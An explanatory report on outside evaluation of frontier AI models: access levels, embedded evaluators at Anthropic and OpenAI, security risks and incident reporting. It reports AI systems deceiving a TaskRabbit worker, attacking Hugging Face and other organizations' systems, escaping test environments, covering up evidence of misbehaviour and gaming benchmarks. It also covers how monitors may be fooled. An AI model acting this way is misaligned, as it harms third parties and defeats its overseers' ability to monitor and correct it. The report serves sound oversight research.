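# How Outside Safety Researchers Work with Frontier AI Companies: Capability Evaluations, Incident Reporting and Safeguards

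## Who the outside safety researchers are and what they do with AI companies

Frontier AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They test their own models for danger, and since 2023 they have also given access to outside evaluators. These are people and organizations the companies do not employ, who test the models or examine a company's safety practices. Much of this work is voluntary, so the company decides who gets access, what they can see and how long their access lasts.

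### The parties

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. It tries to determine whether developers are on track to lose control of them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit, focuses on models that might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving their users or designers. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and SecureBio works on biological risk.

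Governments have their own testers, usually in a body called an AI institute. The British one opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. State testers can draw on national security expertise, which helps them judge what a hostile group could do with a model.

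Academics have done much of the thinking about the access that evaluators need. Commercial firms also evaluate AI systems. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that the defence contractor Booz Allen does this for clients, and that its head of AI thinks many existing evaluations measure only performance. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the established safety groups too close to the AI companies, so it is unclear who will do this work in future.

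### What each side wants

Outside evaluators want models to test, time to test them, and internal information to interpret the results, while companies want expertise they lack and the credibility of an outside review. Apollo Research argues that a developer may be unable to prove a safety claim without exposing sensitive details, whereas an outsider can review those details and publish only the conclusion. Apollo also argues that expertise in detecting scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) does not give any developer a competitive edge, so one outside team could serve several developers.

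The burdens of outside access fall mostly on the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, name two: the risk that proprietary or security-critical information leaks, and the staff time needed to supervise visitors. They think practices from other industries can limit both, such as temporary accounts, audit trails, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated liaison. Evaluators also have information to protect, such as the test questions they hold back, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the questions reach the developer and enter the training data, a good score no longer means much.

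Some evaluators have adopted detailed confidentiality procedures to earn companies' trust. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename.

Outside evaluators can be short of time. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Conditions had not obviously improved by July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described researchers sharing a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly hitting its usage limits. Longer evaluations also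 have a drawback, because the company may keep changing the model while the evaluators work on an older version.

### Three connected practices

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually in a field where the ability could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) is an early statement of the idea by researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several other institutions. It distinguished dangerous capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm.

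Some evaluation methods take much more work than others. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists automated question sets, tasks for agents, sessions in which experts probe the model by hand, and studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than with a search engine. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. A weak result may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions.

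Safeguard testers try to get past the measures that stop or limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts. They need these safeguards set up as users will meet them, whereas capability testers want them off, because a model that refuses every dangerous request will look less capable than it is.

Incident reporting covers events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside what it was authorised to do. In September 2026 OpenAI offered a voluntary scheme for reporting such events publicly. Curi noted that the scheme would involve third-party auditors in the more complex cases.

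Thresholds connect capability evaluations, safeguards and incident reporting. UK AISI would like developers and governments to set in advance which abilities signal severe risk, which test results would show them, and what must follow. Suppose tests show that a model can break into a well-defended company network unaided. The developer would then have to add safeguards, and outside researchers would test them by attacking them. If a criminal later used the model for a break-in, the incident report would show that a safeguard had failed, and perhaps that the testers had tried the wrong attacks. UK AISI called a complete set of thresholds a gold standard to work towards; none existed when it wrote this.

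### Where outsiders enter a model's life

A developer trains a model over a long period, saving versions called checkpoints along the way. Its own staff and systems then start using the model, often well before the public can, in a stage called internal deployment. Public release comes last, and outside testing has been concentrated just before it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues against relying on testing before release, which suits products that mainly endanger their customers, such as cars and toys. It lists three dangers that arise earlier for AI models: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it in secret, and the model may itself pursue goals nobody intended while working inside the company. A company can mostly end the risks of release or internal use by withdrawing the model or no longer using it internally, but someone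 can steal a trained model even if nobody is using it.

The case grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

Outside researchers now work at most stages of a model's development and use, though very unevenly. Some of their work starts after release and needs no permission. METR, for example, tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement. Outsiders have only recently begun working at the internal deployment stage. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.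 Training has been the hardest stage for outsiders to reach. OpenAI has promised the assessors in its November 2026 programme access to some training processes, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators sort access to a model by how much of its inner workings they can see. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. A tester might ask for help breaking into a server, read the reply, then rephrase the request. As Charnock and colleagues define it, black-box access can also include a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse, and the option of switching off the filters.

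Testers can miss rare failures because they see only a sample of a model's answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), but some of the model's millions of users will see it.

Grey-box access gives evaluators partial access to a model's internals. It commonly includes log-probabilities, the numbers that express how likely the model was to produce each word or word fragment. An evaluator can combine these numbers to calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer, without waiting for it to give that answer. Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses, to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Companies worry that log-probabilities can also help a skilled outsider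 work out details of the model's size and architecture.

With white-box access, evaluators can see and alter the model's internal calculations. They might look for the pattern of activity that accompanies false statements, then check whether it appears when the model says it would never misbehave. Apollo Research thinks such methods matter more as models acquire evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested, because a deceptive model could behave well in every test based only on its answers. White-box access also creates the greatest risk of the model being stolen, although the company can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface.

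The boundaries between these kinds of access are not firm. Charnock and colleagues place ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the 2024 paper from which they take much of their scheme, lists it under white-box access. The 2024 paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the company's internal findings. Examining a model's internals cannot replace this access when researchers want to check whether the company's monitoring covers all of its agents.

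### From testing models to assessing companies

The first well-known outside tests took place in early 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave early access to GPT-4 and Claude to a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team, ARC Evals, later became METR. It tested whether a model could replicate autonomously, which meant copying itself to a new server and earning the money to keep running, if nobody tried to stop it.

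The team's leader, Beth Barnes, explained the procedure in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. The team imagined the easiest way a model might seize power, picked out the hardest steps, and set them as tasks. It watched where the model failed, supplied a missing tool, and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person clicked on whatever it asked for. Staff sometimes chose the best of several proposed actions, or corrected an invented fact, to see whether a deeper failure of reasoning lay behind the mistake. GPT-4 once asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The team's write-up, *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks* (LMAs are language model agents), covers four agents and twelve tasks, from finding information in a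 file to running a whole phishing attack.

ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication, but this was only partly reassuring. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version released to the public, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

These tests did not begin a standing arrangement, though many people in AI safety thought they had. According to a public complaint in May 2024, METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and outside evaluation before release had nearly stopped at the leading companies. METR's own dated list is consistent with the complaint, showing no model evaluation between March 2023 and August 2024.

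*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR's reply to its critics, stated that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The tests were informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release, and METR had too little access for a proper evaluation. An auditor ordinarily has a right to see the books and a duty to report on them, and METR had neither. More recently, in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) warns that talk of verifying and auditing is ahead of the science, since companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could check.

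Governments were meanwhile building their own capacity. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for federal testing guidelines, and TIME reported that companies would then have to share their results with the government. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the US institute grew out of the same order. By the end of its first year, UK AISI had carried out several pre-release tests and begun joint testing with its US counterpart. It declined to certify anything as safe, saying the science was too young.

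Outside testing then became more regular. METR lists twelve evaluation reports between August 2024 and November 2025, nine of them in partnership with a developer. It lists only two for 2026, but its other kinds of review have grown. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues how much danger its models pose. It also carried out broader assessments in February and March (published as its Frontier Risk Report) and again from August to October. In this work, METR examines how a company uses and controls its models internally, which a test of the finished product cannot reveal. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

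Three positions have emerged from this history. Some researchers want evaluators to work inside the companies with employee-level access, close to what staff doing comparable risk assessments have. Others want the company to limit access to the models, data and people agreed for each assessment. A third group wants oversight that does not depend on the company's consent. They disagree on six questions: whether evaluators can stay independent of the companies that give them access, what capability evaluations can show as models advance, whether outside testing makes safeguards stronger, whether companies report incidents without being forced to, whether they act on what evaluators find, and whether these arrangements can work across national borders.

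## The case for evaluators who work inside the company with employee-level access

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company for weeks or months and uses its internal systems. Supporters want these evaluators to have employee-level access. They argue that much of the danger lies in how a company trains, uses and supervises its models, and that a test of the finished product can't show this.

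Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes an argument similar to Apollo Research's, that outsiders can examine information too sensitive to publish and report their conclusions. Anthropic's stated goal is for evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

### Why a test of the finished model is not enough

In its 2026 essay on embedded evaluators, Apollo Research argued that testing only the final checkpoint fails, partly because risks arise during internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says this stage can last weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Evaluators who arrive a week before release can't see what happened earlier unless the company shows them its records.

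Apollo also argues that the danger depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Suppose two companies run the same model as a coding agent. One blocks open internet access and has someone review every alert from the monitoring system, while the other allows access and leaves the alerts unreviewed. A test of the model would give the same result at both. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the cybersecurity firm XBOW and has had early access to unreleased models, told CNBC that black-box testing can show whether a model can carry out a dangerous task (the story reappears in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026). To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, evaluators may need to see the model's instructions, tools, permissions and safety controls, and the logs of what it tried to do.

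Apollo's remaining reason is that models notice when they are being tested, which Apollo Research (2026) warned in May could undermine the value of the results. Embedded evaluators can also read the records of the model's ordinary work for the company. A model may suspect a test there too, but it would have to behave well through months of real tasks to leave no sign of misbehavior in those records.

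Short stays inside companies have already produced findings that no test of a finished model could have produced. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and a METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. These exercises are good evidence that outsiders notice things a company's own staff have missed, but weaker evidence for embedding evaluators permanently, since three weeks were enough to find the vulnerabilities at OpenAI.

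### Amodei's proposal and the other pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow AI development because models increasingly help build their successors and the industry had suffered a run of safety incidents, some at Anthropic. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described his plan. Every frontier company would first give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards that limit the speed of development. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with measures in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

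The evaluators come first because the later agreements depend on them. A company that promises to slow down can't easily tell whether its rivals are doing the same, since their most advanced work involves models that nobody outside has seen. Amodei called embedding evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, make incidents known, and help judge alignment by examining how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever other companies did.

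Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulators' supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. His evaluators would have similar access but much less authority. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that government examiners at large banks can see internal systems and speak to staff. They can also order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill added that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses even with these powers. According to 凤凰网科技, Ziegler claims only that evaluators, who have no veto, can force a developer to make an informed decision by documenting a risk it missed.

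By 18 September, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had joined Amodei in calling for outside organizations to work inside AI companies. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, Apollo Research understood the companies to have committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo welcomed this as a good first step but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

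### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September, President Trump and representatives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The two-page text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

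- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

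This is less than Amodei asked for. Under the wording Mascellino reports, a company could arguably satisfy it by having an accounting firm review its controls once a year, with no employee-level access and no published findings. The reporting line to the board may be more useful, because managers would find it harder to hide an unwelcome finding.

The Accord also has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

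### The arrangement between Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR. It gave the team company equipment and workspace and lets them use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In September, Amodei had pledged the same access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. The access that began in October is almost equal to theirs, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). How much the difference matters depends on what Anthropic withholds. Withholding customers' data, for example, would weaken a risk assessment much less than withholding training records.

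METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after the announcement, opens with the terms for that assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

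METR controls its conclusions, but readers can't fully check them without evidence that Anthropic controls. In this case, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. SecureBio's work on biological risk complements METR's focus on losing control of AI agents. Accenture is a large consulting firm whose work Anthropic also describes as embedded evaluation. Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organizations, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

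### Five conditions for a credible evaluation

An evaluation needs more than access to be trustworthy. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, lists five conditions, each addressing a different way an evaluation could fail. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, so some signatories were asking for access that their own organizations would use.

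1. **Independence.** Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluating organization or have other significant business with it, and its pay must not depend on what it finds. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Otherwise an evaluator might soften a report to protect its income. METR goes further than the letter and takes no payment for its assessments, while a consulting firm with other services to sell could find this condition harder to meet.

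2. **Different viewpoints.** Companies should admit several organizations, each with expertise in a particular risk, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. If a company admits only one team, that team's blind spots can pass unnoticed into the public verdict. The company could also choose the team most likely to agree with it.

3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. They should be able to speak to the board promptly and without a filter. Without this, a company could take credit for an outside review whose limits nobody else knows. METR's 2023 pilots, which it ran under a non-disclosure agreement, had this weakness.

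4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need reasonable protection against lawsuits brought to punish them, and funding that will continue even if their findings embarrass the company. An evaluator who fears a lawsuit or the loss of its budget may avoid the most damaging questions.

5. **Access equal to that of highly privileged employees.** This covers the systems, data, tools and physical spaces open to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. It also includes candid one-on-one conversations with employees. A company that selects the documents and sits in on every interview can steer an evaluator towards a favourable conclusion without telling a single lie.

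By these standards, Anthropic's arrangement looks strong on access and reasonably good on variety, because it involves three organizations with different backgrounds. Its weakest point is redaction. The letter would allow redactions only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic had a broader right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there.

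The signatories don't regard their list as complete. They want companies and evaluators to standardize such conditions, and they want the conditions enforced. They cite AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for credible evaluations, as an example. Its early adopters were all evaluators: METR, in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026; Transluce, in an evaluation related to mental health; and SecureBio, in its published principles. An evaluator can disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest without anyone's permission, but it can't grant itself access or shield itself from a lawsuit, so the standard will achieve much less if companies don't accept it too.

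### What embedded evaluators would examine

The pledges did not settle what evaluators should examine once they are inside. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* (October 2026), METR proposed that developers work with it to produce and publish evidence on three subjects, through regular assessments of the whole company rather than a single test before each release.

To assess alignment, METR would analyse the company's internal incidents, such as an agent taking an unauthorised action. It would also examine whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse, since training a model until bad behaviour disappears may remove the underlying tendency or only stop the model from showing it.

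The control assessment tests whether the company's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. This still matters if the judgement about alignment turns out to be wrong. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), disabling or fooling monitors would have been very hard for the models of that time. Such a conclusion holds only for the models and monitors assessed, which is a reason to repeat the assessment.

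METR would also estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The faster that research goes, the sooner a reassuring result on alignment or control goes out of date.

Apollo Research instead proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, which embedded evaluators would try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring covers every agent with access to its training code, and an evaluator could disprove this by finding one such agent that is unmonitored. This method gives evaluators something definite to check, but a company could make only the claims it expects evaluators to confirm. METR's approach is less prone to this problem because the evaluator chooses the questions.

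### Cost and reach

Permanent supervision is expensive. Hill told CNBC that in banking it can strengthen large companies, which absorb the cost more easily, and make it harder for small competitors to enter the market. This is less of a worry for embedded evaluators if the duty applies only to frontier companies, as Amodei and the letter's signatories propose, because those companies are among the best-funded in the world. METR, which charges them nothing, reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though this money must also fund its other research.

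Embedding evaluators would take few people. If each of the five companies whose heads called for it admitted a team of six, that would take 30 evaluators, or 90 if each company admitted three teams to cover different risks. Recruiting them may be harder than paying them, because they would need to understand frontier models well enough to notice a misleading evaluation, and Anthropic thinks they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to check even Anthropic.

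Limited reach is the more serious objection. Apollo Research accepts that sharing one expert team among several developers works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry. That had not happened by the end of 2026. Anthropic had admitted a team and OpenAI had run pilots. Meta and Nvidia had signed the Accord, with its looser promise of an outside auditor, but the letter did not credit their heads with calling for embedded evaluators. METR had studied DeepSeek and Qwen models only from the outside. When embedding is voluntary, companies with poor safety practices also have the least reason to invite evaluators in.

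Supporters can fairly reply that partial coverage is still worth having. If the greatest dangers come from the most advanced models, evaluators at two or three leading companies would see a large share of them. The letter's signatories also say explicitly that embedding should complement broader transparency and access for independent researchers, not replace either.

### What employee-level access cannot reveal

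Evaluators with employee-level access can see at most what employees can see, so if a model is hiding something from the company, evaluators who rely on the same logs may miss it too. An agent that can alter the records of its actions can mislead both the company and the evaluators. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure.

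Ziegler pointed out that even evaluators with access to the whole system may miss a serious risk if it appears only under a combination of conditions they never triggered.

No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them, and doubts that anyone can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Employee-level access gives evaluators better evidence, and studying real incidents may help them develop better methods, but they would still not know how much evidence is enough. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

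The public learns much less than the evaluators do. In a December letter to a parliamentary committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, acknowledged that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement and its account of how much the missing evidence mattered.

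## The case for access that the company scopes and secures

Scoped access gives evaluators only what they and the company have agreed on for one assessment. The case for it rests partly on security, because evaluators who see more can leak more. Supporters can also argue that evaluators reach firmer conclusions by examining a narrow question with agreed evidence than by looking around the company generally.

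### What a company could lose

The most obvious thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a model it was still developing, to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

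Training methods can leak without anyone copying a file. An evaluator who learns how a company rescued a failing training run will remember it, and some evaluators work with several competing developers. That knowledge could save a rival many expensive experiments. Hurel and colleagues give the example of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres. But the accused was an insider, and companies already run this risk with thousands of staff. Six outsiders add little to that risk unless they are careless or easier to attack than employees.

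Customers' data is at risk too, since records of an agent's work may contain their code and documents. In August 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to their customer records in Salesforce, and taken large volumes of data. The theft shows how attackers can reach a company's customers through an outside firm it trusts, although Drift wasn't doing evaluations.

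Outside assessments also take staff time. The employees who would have to explain a developer's tests to an outside assessor are often the ones running the next set. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, noted in an August 2025 report that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power.

### Matching protections to the kind of access

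Hurel and colleagues want companies to match their protections to each kind of access rather than refuse access outright. They consulted 39 experts, including company staff, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists, mainly through three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project.

Their main tool is a matrix that sets six types of access against seven risks and gives each combination an indicative severity rating. The types of access range from sending a model requests, through reading or altering its internals, to seeing its training data and the computers it runs on. The risks are that someone will:

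- steal the model
- learn enough to rebuild it
- tamper with it
- get past its safeguards
- steal an evaluator's login details
- go on using access that should have ended
- expose sensitive information by mistake.

Even with black-box access, the shallowest kind, someone who stole an evaluator's login could send requests in bulk and train a copy of the model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has said that DeepSeek may have distilled its models through ordinary access. The risk grows if the evaluator also has access to log-probabilities, which give a thief more information than the answers alone.

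The paper sorts its remedies into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assigns each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, ending it on a set date, and planning as if an attacker were already inside. For the evaluator in this example, a company could limit the number of requests, watch for unusual patterns and close the account when the assessment ends.

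The severity ratings are expert judgement, because companies have disclosed too few incidents to measure how often they happen. The paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that its examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. The matrix is therefore more useful for choosing protections than for judging how dangerous evaluators are.

Security is a strong reason to control where evaluators work, but it doesn't clearly favour limiting what they see there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that working inside a company can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. An evaluator who reads training records on a company laptop in the company's office may be a smaller risk than one who receives a few of them by email.

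### Evaluators as targets

Companies have good reason to ask how well evaluators protect themselves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring, along with a simplified account of how it sorts the company data it holds:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has made public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and the keys for using those models |
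| Sensitive model access | Outputs of private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Model architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents |

METR puts information barriers around sensitive model access and highly sensitive information, so that only some of its staff can reach them.

In March, a researcher with no access to either was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and got one of the agents to reveal the key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so much computing. Nobody was paying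 for the credits, so there was no natural limit on spending.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. They used AI agents heavily. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool with a bug that could have given outsiders unpublished data. The database wasn't supposed to contain data from sensitive models, but some had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private.

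METR and its security consultants believe that no sensitive information leaked in either case. The barriers worked in March, when the researcher had nothing more valuable to lose. In May METR was partly lucky, because sensitive data was on the wrong side of a barrier. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added spending alerts where it can.

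Testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and broke into three organizations' systems. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organizations during tests with the same firm, Irregular, and the companies blamed a misconfiguration. These incidents support strict rules for outside testers, but tests that developers run themselves can be risky too. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

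### When a narrow question is enough

The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs that an outside assessor can do:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may repeat its tests, review its methods, or examine whether its evidence supports its conclusion.
- **Robustness** means testing the model with the assessor's own methods, or attacking its safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

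The appropriate amount of outside assessment depends on the model. The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold of dangerous capability, while one near or past a threshold may also need independent tests. It considers outside assessment especially useful for new kinds of safeguard, and for specialized or classified subjects where a company lacks data or expertise. Assessors should get only the information they need, and before receiving it, they should show that they can protect it.

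This scheme is weak because a company judges how close its model is to a threshold largely from its own tests. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the company will order the lightest check for a model that needs the most thorough one. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent internal teams to do some of the open-ended testing, which would save time but wouldn't give the public an outsider's view.

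A narrow review can still work well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious group could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few organizations outside the major AI companies could have run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and gave outside assessors its methods and results. Over several weeks, the assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

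Those assessors probably achieved more than they would have with a small experiment of their own. But they relied on OpenAI to run its experiment properly, and the Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch errors in how a company carried out its tests.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state exactly what claim a test is meant to support and to give evidence that the result is valid. There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe, but there is one for whether it can break into a particular practice network with a given set of tools and budget, and another team could repeat it. The playbook deliberately leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which is the main subject of OpenAI's pilots. The strongest argument for narrow questions therefore applies least to the work OpenAI has commissioned.

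On 22 September 2026, OpenAI set out its priorities for outside assessors in four areas and seven principles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains the two terms these priorities depend on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, such as "our monitoring would detect an agent that tried to copy itself". A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, and states the remaining risk.

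OpenAI wants several assessors to each examine the part of its safety cases that matches their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether its safeguards withstand attacks. Companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

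### OpenAI's pilots

The first agreements followed eight weeks later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of 16 November. OpenAI calls the visitors "embedded assessors", though each has a defined subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the assignments:

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
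| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed |
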